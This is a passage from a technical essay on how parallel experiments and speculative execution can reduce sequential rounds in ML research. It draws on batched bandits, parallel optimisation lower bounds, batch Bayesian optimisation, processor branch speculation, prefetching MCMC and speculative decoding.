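This holds for every P, as long as ε is below a fixed fraction of the steepest slope allowed and ρΔ is above a fixed multiple of ε². No randomised method can do better, even if each query also returns all the slope information at that point.

### Choosing among noisy options

Learning rates come in order, but a lab often compares options that don't, such as three data mixtures. Results may also be noisy, so the lab has to try each option several times. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. A player has T trials to divide among several options with unknown average payoffs. Regret is the total payoff lost compared with choosing the best option every time. If the player sees results only at the end of each batch of trials, the problem is a batched bandit.

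In *Batched bandit problems* (2015), Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues almost completely solved the case of two options. They assumed that T is known in advance, that trials are independent, that the noise is no more extreme than a bell curve's, and that the average payoffs differ by at most one. In their method, the player tries both options equally often in the first batch, then runs a statistical test. If one option is clearly better, the player sticks with it. If not, the player tries both again in the next batch. If neither is clearly better by the time the last batch begins, the player picks the one with the higher average.

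With M batches, the worst-case regret grows as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))), apart from logarithmic factors, and no method with M batches can do better than that rate. For 10,000 trials, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Batches | Growth of worst-case regret | Value for T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 10,000 |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 193 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 136 |
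| 5 | T^(16/31) | 116 |
| No limit | T^(1/2) | 100 |

Most of the benefit of watching every result therefore comes from the first two or three pauses. The number of batches needed to match the rate possible with unlimited batches grows only as log log T, so it hardly changes even for enormous experiments. The batches should start small and grow. By the same rough arithmetic, a player with three batches should pause after about 190 trials and again after about 2,700.

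A stricter standard requires more batches. When one option is much better than the other, a player who sees every result has far less regret than in the worst case, and matching that performance takes about log T batches. Gao, Han and colleagues extended both results to any number of options with normally distributed payoffs in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019), and proved that log log T batches are necessary for the worst-case standard and log T / log log T for the stricter one. These limits hold even if the player uses earlier results to choose the size of each batch. There is also little reason to use many more batches, because according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), batches beyond a fixed multiple of log T reduce regret by at most a constant factor.

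Simulations agree with the theory. Gao and colleagues simulated 50,000 trials of three options paying 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 on average, and found that four batches came close to a standard method that updates after every result. In one simulation by Perchet and colleagues, five batches beat a method that used roughly 50, for totals between 10,000 and 40,000 trials. Outside such ranges, the method with more batches usually had lower regret, but fewer batches take less time. For a medical study that measures infections six months after treatment, Perchet and colleagues calculated that their batches would take a year and a half, while the rival method could need 56 batches and 28 years.

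Regret is a useful measure in medicine, where each trial affects a patient. A research lab cares more about picking the right option at the end than about how badly its discarded runs did. Arpit Agarwal and colleagues studied this goal in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (2017) and also found that a handful of rounds performed almost as well as a fully sequential approach. A lab can adapt within a round too, by stopping weak runs early.

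### Problems where breadth barely helps

Training a neural network is itself a step-by-step search for weights that give a low loss. Theorists have studied whether testing a huge number of points at once could replace many of the steps in a simpler case, that of convex functions. These are shaped like a bowl, so going downhill never ends in a dip that isn't the lowest point.

In the standard problem, the searcher looks for the lowest point of a convex function of d variables inside a ball of radius one. The function may have kinks, but its slope never exceeds one. Each query returns the height and slope at a chosen point, and the searcher wants to get within ε of the lowest height. Gradient descent makes one query per round and then steps downhill. It needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

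Arkadi Nemirovski asked in 1994 whether many queries per round could reduce that number. He proved that for a long stretch they can't, in a version of the problem that measures distance by the largest single coordinate. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, obtained a similar result for ordinary distance. They allowed any number of queries per round that is polynomial in d, meaning at most some fixed power such as d² or d^10. For every randomised method that uses r rounds, with r well below d^(1/3)/log d, some function leaves an error of at least about

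GD / (2√(r + 1))

where G is the steepest slope and D is the width of the search region. Apart from small corrections, one query per round already achieves this rate.

*Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) showed that, for a problem with d variables, parallel queries don't help until about √d rounds, up from the earlier limit of about d^(1/3), and that they do help after that. With 100 million variables, √d is 10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reaching an error ε of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds, whether each round has one query or trillions. For an error of 0.001, gradient descent needs about a million rounds, while the paper's parallel method needs d^(1/3)/ε^(2/3), or about 46,000. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that this was optimal, and *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic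 Functional Constraints* (2026) lists a lower bound of the same size.

The proofs use functions that hide their information in layers. Nemirovski's function contains a sequence of random directions, v₁, v₂ and so on up to v_N, and its height at a point x is the largest of the values

vᵢ · x − iγ

where vᵢ · x measures how far x lies along direction vᵢ, and γ is a small constant. To get near the bottom, the searcher has to move against all the directions, so it has to discover every one of them. But in a space with very many dimensions, any point chosen without knowing a direction is almost perpendicular to it. The products vᵢ · x for unknown directions are therefore all close to zero, and the penalty iγ makes the first unknown direction outweigh the later ones. A query can reveal that direction but nothing about those behind it. Thousands of queries in the same round all reveal the same one,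 so N directions take about N rounds.

*Sharp Lower Bounds for Parallel Log-Concave Sampling* (Dogariu, 2026) describes such constructions as a series of gates, where each closed gate hides what the searcher needs to open the next. The paper applies this idea to drawing random samples from a broad class of single-peaked distributions. Smoothness conditions on these distributions allow only about log d gates, and with a polynomial number of queries per round, about log d rounds are both necessary and sufficient.

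A player in a bandit problem knows all the options from the start, so one round can test every option, and the results only narrow the list. On an ordered line, every query likewise gives information about all the remaining candidates. In the hard convex problems, the searcher can't choose a useful second query until the first has been answered. Guessing would eventually work, but there are so many possible directions that the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with d.

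Liu's results show that the benefit of running more queries per round can depend on dimension, even for the same task. On a line, more queries per round reduce the number of rounds according to the logarithmic rule. In a high enough dimension, the task takes on the order of ρG²Δ/ε⁴ rounds with any polynomial number of queries per round, where G is the steepest slope. The high-dimensional result requires ε² to be below a fixed fraction of both G² and ρΔ, and Δ to be at most G⁴/(ρε²).

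A problem with many variables doesn't always need many rounds, though. Balkanski and Singer give the example of choosing a limited number of items from n when each item adds less value the more items have already been chosen. Parallel queries reduced the rounds needed for a good approximate answer from the order of n to the order of log n.

These lower bounds describe worst cases, using functions that mathematicians built to hide information, so real training problems may be easier. The bounds also don't limit the use of many chips to calculate a single step faster. They are only an analogy for research, but a useful one. Tuning a handful of known settings resembles a bandit problem, especially if, as Bergstra and Bengio found, only a few of the settings matter. Developing a new method, where researchers study one failure to get ideas for the next attempt, may be closer to a series of gates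 that must be passed in order.

### Picking a batch without waiting

A lab can use the results it already has to choose several new trials at once, which is a middle option between a single random sweep and a fully sequential search. The usual tool is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model, most often a Gaussian process, to the results so far. A Gaussian process gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty for every untested combination of settings, on the assumption that similar settings give similar scores. A formula then uses both to pick the next trial, favouring settings that look good or are unexplored.

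This procedure chooses one trial at a time. If a lab takes the three highest-ranked combinations, they will usually be almost identical, and the second and third runs will add little. A common solution is for the program to pick the first trial, give it a placeholder result, update the model and pick the second, and so on until the batch is full. The real results replace the placeholders when they come in.

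*Efficient Conditioning* (Nagaswetha and Pathak, 2026) compares three kinds of placeholder. The "constant liar" fills in a fixed number, such as the best, worst or average score so far. The "kriging believer" fills in the model's prediction, and "fantasies" are random draws from the model's predicted distribution of results. All three work because, in a Gaussian process with fixed settings, adding a result at a point lowers the uncertainty there, whatever the result is. The program therefore chooses its next trial elsewhere, even if the placeholder is wrong.

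In small batches, using placeholders reduces the progress per trial very little. On a standard test function with six settings and 50 trials, Nagaswetha and Pathak found that batches of two or three made nearly as much progress per trial as choosing one at a time. A lab using batches of three would get almost the same answer in about a third of the rounds. Random batches did worst, and the choice of placeholder mattered, since one version of the constant liar was noticeably slower. When they replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks or random forests (collections of decision trees), the method chose the same point for every trial in a batch. Retraining the neural networks after each placeholder fixed this, but took about 15 times as long.

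Thompson sampling needs no placeholders. For each machine, the program can draw a curve at random from all those that fit the data so far, then test the settings that would be best if that curve were true. Because the curves differ, the machines tend to test different settings. *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) proved that n trials spread over several machines are essentially as good as n trials in sequence. It also showed that, under a time limit and with enough trials, starting a new trial whenever a machine becomes free is better than waiting for the whole batch to finish. This matters when some runs take much longer than others.

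Machines that draw curves independently may still choose similar settings. Sugiura, Takeuchi and Takeno (2026), in *Randomized Kriging Believer for Parallel Bayesian Optimization with Regret Bounds*, therefore combined the two ideas. Their program fills in the unfinished trials with values from one random curve, then picks the next trial as usual. They proved that the expected shortfall of the final choice has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of machines. Older limits on the total shortfall over all trials were multiplied by the batch size. *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2026) gives a limit in which the batch size is a separate, added term, which matters less as the number of trials grows.

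*Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compared choosing one trial at a time with using batches of one to five times the number of settings, or 10 to 50 trials for a problem with ten settings. Choosing one at a time made the fastest progress per trial, and larger batches were generally slower. The largest batches still reached competitive final results, and they needed only about a twentieth of the processor time because the program updated its model less often. Placeholders can keep the trials in a batch apart, but they add no information about which settings are good. If a lab runs all its trials in one batch, Bayesian optimisation becomes little more than a well-spaced sweep.

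## Running every branch several steps ahead, and why the cost grows exponentially

A lab can run a batch of experiments at once only if it can specify them all before seeing any results. When each result determines the next experiment, the lab can still avoid waiting by running every experiment it might need. It starts the first experiment, every possible second experiment, every possible third, and so on, all on the same day. Once the results are in, it keeps the sequence of experiments it would have chosen one at a time and discards the rest.

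### The size of the full tree

Suppose that every experiment has b possible results and that each result leads to a different next experiment. The first step takes one experiment, the second takes b, the third takes b², and the last of d steps takes b^(d−1). The total is

S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1)

Multiplying S by b moves every term along by one place, so subtracting S from bS leaves only b^d − 1. Therefore

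S = (b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

The lab uses one experiment from each step, or d in all.

| Possible results per experiment (b) | Steps (d) | Experiments run | Experiments used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,023 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 781 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 111,111 | 6 |

Turned around, the formula gives the number of steps that N experiments can cover in one round:

d = log base b of (N(b − 1) + 1), rounded down

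If each experiment has b possible results, each extra step multiplies the number of runs needed by roughly b, so the number of steps covered grows only with the logarithm of compute. With two possible results per experiment, a lab can cover nine steps with 1,000 runs and 19 with a million. With ten possible results, the same increase in runs takes it from three steps to six.

Whether a lab can afford this depends on the price of a run. Suppose a run takes five minutes on one chip that rents for $2 an hour, so it costs about 17 cents. Ten steps run in series, with two possible results each, would take 50 minutes and cost about $1.70. Running the full tree at once would take five minutes and cost about $170, if the lab can get 1,023 chips. A team that would otherwise sit idle might well pay that to save 45 minutes.

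Now suppose a run costs $1 million, which pays for about 20 days on 1,024 chips at the same rent. The full tree would finish about six months sooner than the series, but it would cost about $1 billion instead of $10 million and occupy more than a million chips.

With expensive runs, a lab can look only a little way ahead, pause for the results, and look ahead again. For the same ten steps:

| Steps covered in each round | Rounds | Total runs | Cost at $1 million a run |
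|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | $10 million |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | $15 million |
| 5 | 2 | 62 | $62 million |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 | $1,023 million |

Running every branch two steps ahead halves the waiting time but costs 50% more, which many labs would accept for an urgent project. Running every branch many steps ahead makes sense only when each run costs a few dollars or less.

The 31-run rounds in the search for the highest stable learning rate were full trees of this kind, each covering five steps of halving.

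### Processors that follow both sides of a jump

Computer designers have studied the same problem since at least the 1970s. At a conditional jump, the result of a test, such as whether a bank balance is below zero, determines which instructions a program runs next. The processor can wait for the result, predict it, or execute the instructions on both sides and discard the set it didn't need. Following both sides of every jump is full look-ahead with b = 2.

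Riseman and Foster (1972), in *The Inhibition of Potential Parallelism by Conditional Jumps*, examined how fast seven programs written for the CDC-3600, an ordinary computer of the time, would run on a machine with unlimited memory and hardware that executed every instruction as early as possible. Uht and Sindagi, in *Disjoint Eager Execution*, put the resulting speed-up at 25 times, using a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the programs that gained least. But even a tenfold speed-up was impractical, because the machine had to handle up to 16 undecided jumps at once in a typical program, and following both sides of all of them would take 2^16, or 65,536, sets of hardware.

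Twenty years later, Lam and Wilson (1992), in *Limits of Control Flow on Parallelism*, repeated the exercise with newer programs. In the seven that did little numerical work, a conditional jump came about every six instructions. A machine that waited at every jump ran these programs an average of 2.1 times as fast as one that executed a single instruction at a time. A machine given every jump's result in advance averaged 158 times as fast, with a range from 47 to nearly 3,300 depending on the program. Both averages are upper limits, because the simulated machines had unlimited hardware and other advantages that real ones lack. Lam and Wilson noted that a real machine could match the second speed-up only by executing every possible path, which requires hardware that grows exponentially with the number of undecided jumps.

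The first level of look-ahead helps most, and further levels help less. Wall (1994), in *Speculative Execution and Instruction-Level Parallelism*, simulated twelve programs and found that following both paths past one jump made them about 30% to 50% faster, depending on how well the rest of the machine worked. Going eight jumps deep, which can mean 256 paths, did only about as well as a small predictor that used past results to pick the likelier path and followed only that one. This is one reason designers mostly chose prediction.

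Some processors did follow both sides of a branch where the speculative work needed few resources. According to *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* (Uht, Sindagi and Somanathan, 1997), the IBM 360/91 and the Sun SuperSparc did this to fetch and decode instructions, the steps before execution.

### Sampling several steps ahead

A similar tree appears in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of drawing random samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. The program starts at some point and proposes a move to another. It calculates how probable the new point is compared with the current one, then uses that ratio and a random number to accept or reject the move. The next proposal starts from the new point if the program accepts the move, and from the old one if it doesn't. The program repeats this thousands of times, and each step has to wait for the one before.

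Running many such chains side by side is easy and produces more samples in the same time. But it doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps each chain needs to get through its burn-in, the early stretch in which its position depends on where it started.

*Parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo Simulation by Pre-Fetching* (Brockwell, 2005) proposes speeding up a single chain by calculating probabilities before it is clear which ones the program will need. For two steps, the program draws one proposal for the first step and two for the second, one in case it accepts the first proposal and one in case it rejects it. It calculates all the probabilities at the same time, then makes its two decisions in order. The decisions take almost no time.

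In Brockwell's scheme, computing h steps at once takes 2^h processors, so P processors give a speed-up of log₂ P. With 1,024 processors, the chain runs at most ten times faster. One of the processors recalculates the probability of the current point, which has usually been computed already. In *Accelerating Metropolis–Hastings algorithms*, Banterle, Grazian and Robert (2014) leave out that processor and cover three steps with seven processors, one for the first step, two for the second and four for the third.

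Brockwell tested the method on a cluster of 32 machines with two processors each. The chain took 10,000 steps, and each probability took about eight milliseconds to calculate. With four processors the speed roughly doubled, as the theory predicts. With eight or more, the speedup fell increasingly short of the prediction, partly because every round had to wait for its slowest calculation, and a larger round is more likely to contain a slow one. Brockwell suggested giving the same calculation to several processors and taking the first answer, or moving down the tree as soon as the relevant results arrive and cancelling the remaining calculations. The second idea would help a lab whose runs sometimes crash or stall, since the lab could ignore problems on branches it had already ruled out. It would save little compute if all the runs took equally long, because the unneeded runs would finish at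 the same time as the others.

The method never became popular. In *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016), Angelino, Johnson and Adams confirmed that the speed-up is logarithmic, ignoring overheads, and remarked that the idea seemed to have received little attention.

### Follow-ups that nobody can list in advance

Every possible follow-up is known beforehand in processors and samplers, an advantage that researchers often lack. A program already contains the instructions for both sides of a jump. A sampler can draw all its random numbers before it starts, and these determine every possible proposal, as Banterle and colleagues explain.

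A training run returns a loss, such as 2.314, along with curves, test scores and logs. If every different loss called for a different next experiment, b would be practically infinite, so the lab has to sort the possible results into a few bands according to what it would do next. Ten steps take 1,023 runs with two bands, "better" and "not better", and 349,525 with four. Wider bands save runs but make the follow-ups cruder, because an experiment prepared for any improvement can't take account of how large the improvement was.

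A more serious problem is that nobody may have thought of the right follow-up. Suppose a lab is studying sudden jumps in the loss and has planned what to run if a lower learning rate helps and what to run if it doesn't. While reading the logs, a researcher notices that every jump comes just after a batch of corrupted documents. The obvious next experiment is to remove those documents, but it isn't in the tree. Running more branches wouldn't have helped, because nobody knew to include this one.

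Even a modest rate of surprises puts a ceiling on the method. Suppose that each result has a one-in-five chance of calling for an experiment that the lab didn't list. The first experiment in the tree is always useful, the second is useful with probability 0.8, the third with probability 0.8², and so on. A tree of ten steps then yields, on average,

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^9 = 4.5

useful steps for its 1,023 runs. A tree of any depth yields fewer than five. In general, if a share u of results brings a surprise, full look-ahead can cover at most 1/u steps per round on average, however much compute the lab has. When surprises are common, compute stops buying even the slow logarithmic gain.

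Research also tends to get more expensive as it goes on, whereas each step of a sampler takes about the same amount of compute. This matters because most of the runs in a full tree are in its last steps. With two possible results per experiment, a ten-step tree has 1,023 runs, and 512 of them are in the tenth step.

In the project with two architectures, suppose the final, large-scale test uses as much compute as 100 small runs. A lab that waits for every result does two comparison runs, three tuning runs and the large test, which together equal 105 small runs. Tuning both architectures on the first day saves a day and adds three small runs, for a total of 108. Also running all six possible large tests on the first day saves a second day, but adds the equivalent of 500 small runs, for a total of 608.

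### Experiments that several branches share

In another respect, research is easier than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that every branch needs its own experiments, but different results often lead to the same next step. If a lab will need a better test of long documents whichever architecture wins, it can start building it now without risking wasted work.

Lam and Wilson measured how much this matters in processors. Some instructions after a jump are needed whichever way the jump goes, but a simple processor that guesses wrongly throws them away with everything else and then executes them again. The simulated machine that did this averaged a speed-up of 6.8. Keeping the work that both sides needed raised the average to 13.3, and letting the machine also work on several independent parts of the program at once raised it to 39.6.

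A machine that never guessed still averaged 7.0 if it could work on several parts of the program at once and each instruction waited only for the jumps that decided whether it would run. That was slightly better than the machine that guessed and threw everything away after a mistake. For a lab, this suggests that working out which experiments depend on a result may save as much time as predicting the result, without any speculative runs.

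Suppose a lab has ten possible changes to a training recipe. It tests them in a fixed order and keeps each one that improves the model, as Hugging Face did with SmolLM3. This takes ten runs if the lab waits for each result, but 1,023 if it runs every branch in advance. The third test can take four forms, because the lab may have kept both earlier changes, only the first, only the second, or neither. The number of forms doubles with each test, so the tenth can take 512. The 1,023 runs cover every combination of one or more changes, and adding the unchanged baseline gives the full factorial design for ten changes.

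Suppose the changes don't interact. All 512 forms of the tenth test would then show the same effect from the tenth change, so the lab needs only one of them. The same is true of every other test, so the tree shrinks from 1,023 runs to ten, and the lab can run all ten on the first day, alongside the baseline.

Some changes usually interact, but the tree may still shrink a great deal. Suppose the ten changes form five pairs, and the two changes in each pair affect each other but nothing else. Each pair then takes three runs: the first change alone, the second alone, and both together. That makes 15 runs plus the baseline, still in a single round.

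The lab can check its assumption by training one more model with all the successful changes together:

| Method | Runs, including the baseline | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One change after another | 11 | 10 |
| Full tree | 1,024 | 1 |
| Each change alone, then the winners together | 12 | 2 |

If the changes are independent, one extra run saves eight rounds. If the combined model's improvement falls short of the sum of the separate improvements by more than the noise between runs, some of the changes conflict and the lab has to go back and test combinations.

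## Running only the likeliest branches

A full tree uses as much compute on results nobody expects as on results almost everybody expects. Researchers usually have some idea of how an experiment will turn out, so a lab can run only the branches it will probably need. The guesses can come from any source, because the arithmetic depends only on how often they are right.

### Following a single guess

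Suppose that a lab guesses each result correctly with probability p, and that each guess is right or wrong independently of the others. The lab starts the first experiment, the one that would follow its expected result, the one that would follow that, and so on, until it has d experiments on a single path. The first is always useful, and each later one only if every guess before it was right. As with surprises in the full tree, the chance of being useful shrinks by the same factor at each step, so on average the round completes

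1 + p + p² + … + p^(d−1) = (1 − p^d) / (1 − p)

steps. However long the path, this never exceeds 1/(1 − p), which is 2 steps at p = 0.5, 3.3 at 0.7 and 10 at 0.9. A lab gets close to the ceiling quickly. At p = 0.7, seven experiments complete 3.06 steps on average, and a thousand would complete 3.33.

### Backing up the doubtful guesses

In 1995, Uht and Sindagi proposed a better rule for processors, which they called disjoint eager execution. The designer gives each new unit of hardware to the unexplored branch the program is most likely to need, wherever it lies in the tree. A branch's probability is the product of the probabilities of all the results that lead to it.

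Suppose p = 0.7, each experiment has two possible results, and the lab has enough compute to run six speculative experiments alongside the first. The most likely one follows the expected result of the first experiment and has a probability of 0.7. The next two on that path have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.34. The one after those has a probability of only 0.24, so the lab first adds the follow-up to the unexpected first result, which has a probability of 0.3.

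| Six speculative experiments | Probability that the lab needs each | Useful on average |
|---|---|---|
| One path, six deep | 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.24, 0.17, 0.12 | 2.06 |
| Both branches, two levels deep | 0.70, 0.30, 0.49, 0.21, 0.21, 0.09 | 2.00 |
| Likeliest branches first | 0.70, 0.49, 0.34, 0.30, 0.24, 0.21 | 2.28 |

Counting the first experiment, which always runs, the three methods complete 3.06, 3.00 and 3.28 steps.

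No other six experiments would do better on average. The experiments that the lab turns out to need form a single path, so the average number of useful ones is the sum of the probabilities in the table, and choosing the most probable experiments gives the largest sum. The chosen experiments always form a connected tree, because an experiment can't be more probable than the one it follows. Pankratov and Alistarh (2025) gave this proof in *Speculative Decoding Speed-of-Light* for speculative decoding, which makes a large language model faster by having a small model guess the next several tokens and the large model check them all at once.

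With six speculative experiments the gain is small, but it grows with compute:

| Experiments per round | p | Steps, one path | Steps, full tree | Steps, likeliest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 31 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 5 | 5.6 |
| 1,023 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 31 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 1,023 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 10 | 20.4 |

The rule follows a single path when guesses are good and compute is scarce, and it produces the full tree when guesses are no better than chance. It does much better than both the single path and the full tree only when the lab has good guesses and a lot of compute.

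A processor can't calculate the probability of every branch fast enough, so Uht and Sindagi used its average prediction accuracy to fix the shape of the tree in advance. For an accuracy of 90% and 34 speculative paths, the tree had a main line 24 jumps deep, with ten more paths leaving it at the first four jumps. In simulations of five programs with limited hardware, Uht and Sindagi reached speed-ups of 26 to 31 times, about 59% of what a machine given the outcome of every jump in advance would achieve. These speed-ups also depended on making each instruction wait only for the jumps that affect it, as in Lam and Wilson's simulations.

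More detailed simulations gave much smaller gains. In *Multipath Execution* (1998), Ahuja, Skadron and colleagues simulated a processor that could follow as many as four paths, but only past jumps where two or more of its last eight predictions had been wrong. A standard set of programs ran 14.4% faster on average. In one program, the processor already predicted 98% of jumps correctly. Following both sides of a jump whenever a path was free cut that program's speed to 0.74 of normal, because the useless paths competed with the useful one. The program ran at 1.02 times normal speed when the processor followed both sides only at doubtful jumps.

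A lab with expensive experiments has to ask the same question about each branch. In the project with two architectures, the lab could start one of the six large tests, at a price of 100 small runs, while it is still tuning both designs. Suppose it gives A a 70% chance of winning and, if A wins, gives the middle learning rate a 60% chance of being best. The test of A at the middle rate then has a 42% chance of being the one it needs. Starting that test early saves 0.42 days on average and wastes the equivalent of 58 small runs, or 138 for each day saved, compared with 500 for starting all six. In general, if a test has a probability P of being needed, starting it one round early costs

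(1 − P) / P

times the price of the test for each round saved. That is a ninth of the price at P = 0.9, and nine times the price at P = 0.1.

### Predictions that improve while the work runs

Angelino, Kohler and colleagues (2014), in *Accelerating MCMC via Parallel Predictive Prefetching*, used the same rule to speed up samplers that accept or reject proposed moves one at a time. Because these samplers reject most proposals, earlier researchers had speculated only along the path where every proposal is rejected. Samplers are commonly tuned to accept about 23% of proposals. Guessing "reject" is then right about 77% of the time, and the single-path formula limits the speed-up to 1/0.23, or about 4.3 times, regardless of the number of processors.

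Angelino and colleagues instead estimated the outcome of each decision separately. With the random numbers drawn in advance, the only unknown is how probable the proposed point is compared with the current one. In the problems they studied, this comparison required adding up one term for every item in a large data set. A small sample of the items gives a rough answer early. The estimate is much more accurate if the program samples the difference between the two points' terms for each item, because the two points usually fit the same items well or badly.

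A master program keeps the tree of possible futures and assigns each processor a point to evaluate. The processors report running totals as they work through the data, which in one test was a million items split into 100 batches. The master uses these totals to update the probability of every branch, treating the predictions as independent, and then moves processors from unlikely branches to more promising ones. If an abandoned branch becomes likely again, another processor continues from where the work stopped. Wrong predictions waste time but can't change the answer, because the program still completes every calculation that the chain needs. All the runs produced exactly the same chain.

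The speed-up over one worker depended heavily on how far the chain had run:

| Workers | First 9,575 steps (burn-in) | First 24,000 steps | First 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.1× | 4.3× | 4.3× |
| 32 | 9.6× | 5.6× | 4.6× |
| 64 | 16.8× | 7.1× | 5.8× |

Early on, the speed-up was close to linear, briefly exceeding 40 times with 64 workers. Burn-in took 16 minutes instead of 4.6 hours. By 50,000 steps, the cumulative speed-up had fallen to about the base-2 logarithm of the number of workers (6 for 64 workers), which is what a full tree achieves. That figure includes the fast start. Between steps 24,000 and 50,000, the speed-up calculated from the recorded times was only about 4.9 with 64 workers.

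The slowdown occurs because the chain's decisions become harder to predict after burn-in. During burn-in, the chain is far from the high-probability region, so the proposed point is usually much better or much worse than the current one, and a small sample of the data is enough to predict the decision. Once the chain reaches that region, it moves between points that are almost equally probable. The decisions then depend on tiny differences, and the predictions often stay uncertain until the processors have gone through nearly all the data.

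Speculation therefore worked better during burn-in, whose samples statisticians normally throw away, than on the samples they keep. This still helped, because the chain has to get through burn-in before it can produce useful samples. But measuring a method's speed only in the easy part of a long search can overstate how much time it saves overall.

### Fewer but longer calls to a language model

In those samplers, a proposal takes almost no computation to make and a lot to evaluate. *PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) applies prefetching to power sampling, where making a proposal also takes a lot of computation because a language model has to write it. Power sampling improves a model's reasoning by making its likely responses even more likely. The sampler takes a response, picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version.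 It does this many times, and each rewrite has to wait for the decision on the previous one.

PreSTO prepares up to 20 rewrites for possible futures in one call to the model. It can prepare a rewrite early only if that rewrite starts no later in the text than the undecided one it would follow. Otherwise the model would have to continue from words it hasn't written yet, and guessing whether the sampler will accept those words doesn't provide them.

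Jiang and colleagues tested three samplers with five language models on seven sets of problems. PreSTO was never slower than the ordinary version of each sampler, and the median speed-ups for the three were 1.71, 1.91 and 2.33 times. Part of the 2.33-times speed-up came from a more efficient implementation that avoided repeated scoring. For the other two samplers, PreSTO made a median of 3.9 times fewer calls, but each call took 2.1 times as long.

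In one test on coding problems, the program filled the tree level by level. Each call completed about five steps instead of one, but took 18 seconds instead of five. The sampler used only about five of the 20 rewrites in each call, and the whole run was 1.44 times as fast. When the program favoured the likeliest branches, each call completed 6.5 steps and the run sped up by a further factor of 1.37. Some of that gain came from avoiding rewrites that the sampler could not reach in the same call. The rest came from predictable decisions. With the model in this test, 67% to 95% of branches, depending on the problem set, had a probability within 0.01 of zero or one.

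*ASAP* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a much more cautious form of the idea to machine-learning experiments. While a training run is in progress, the program predicts the run's score and plans the next trial as if the prediction were true. It keeps the plan if the real score is close enough, and otherwise plans again. The next training run never starts early, so the method can save at most the planning time. It saved up to 25.6% of the time per trial on one task and about 10% on average across nine small tasks, but only a few percent where training took hours.

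Some AI agents start their next action early. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a fast model guessed the next step in tasks such as playing chess or searching the web. Its guesses were right up to 55% of the time and reduced waiting by up to 20%. Under the paper's assumptions, guessing one step ahead can cut the total time by at most half, even if every guess is right. The agent also has to be able to undo a wrong action, which is easy on a chessboard but difficult once it has placed an order or deleted a record.

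### What a predictable result is worth

Good guesses let a lab complete more experiments per round, but a result that the lab could predict tells it less. Information theory measures this in bits. An experiment with two possible results, one of which has probability p, gives on average

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is one bit at p = 0.5, 0.88 at 0.7 and 0.47 at 0.9.

A tree of N experiments with two results each has N + 1 possible exits, the points at which the lab needs an experiment that isn't running. Learning which exit it has reached gives the lab at most log₂(N + 1) bits. Since each completed step gives H bits on average,

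steps per round ≤ log₂(N + 1) / H

For 1,023 experiments, the limit is 10 steps at p = 0.5, 11.3 at 0.7 and 21.3 at 0.9. Running the most likely branches first completes 10, 11.2 and 20.4 steps, close to the limit each time. Multiplying the completed steps by H gives 10, 9.9 and 9.5 bits. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore doubles the number of steps completed in the round, but the lab doesn't learn any more from it.

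Pankratov and Alistarh derived a limit of the same form for speculative decoding. With enough parallel capacity, the number of tokens gained per round approaches the logarithm of that capacity, divided by the average unpredictability of the next token. For one model with eight billion weights, they found conversational text to be about four times as unpredictable as computer code, so the same capacity should gain about four times as many tokens per round on code. This is only a rough guide because they assumed that guesses are based on the exact probabilities and that unpredictability at one position doesn't depend on the text before it, which they admit is unrealistic. EAGLE-3, a leading practical system, falls short of the limit by about a factor of two, which they attributed to imperfect guesses.

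Bits measure how surprising a result is, not how valuable it is. A test with a 95% chance of passing may be worth running if a failure would ruin a training run that costs millions. The exact score may also matter even when the lab can predict whether the test will pass, and some runs are necessary because they produce a checkpoint for later work. Speculation is very useful in these cases because the lab needs the experiment anyway and can start it early with little risk.

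If none of this applies, a lab can save more by skipping a predictable experiment than by starting it early. *MLE-World* (2026) describes AI research agents that predict the outcome of each candidate program and run it only when they have low confidence in the prediction. This reduced the time spent on real runs while broadly maintaining performance. Speculation is most useful when a result is likely enough to act on before it arrives but too important to leave unchecked.

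### Wasted work and shared mistakes

A lab may learn something from an experiment it didn't need, whereas a processor gains nothing from following the wrong side of a jump. For example, tuning the losing architecture might show that both designs fail at high learning rates. Suppose an unneeded experiment is worth a share s of a needed one. An experiment with probability P of being needed is then worth P + (1 − P)s. If s is the same for every branch, the order of the branches stays the same, but more of them are worth running. With s = 0.2, the six likeliest experiments at p = 0.7 are worth 3.03 needed ones instead of 2.28. If the lab would learn much more from some branches than from others, it may be better to run a less likely one first.

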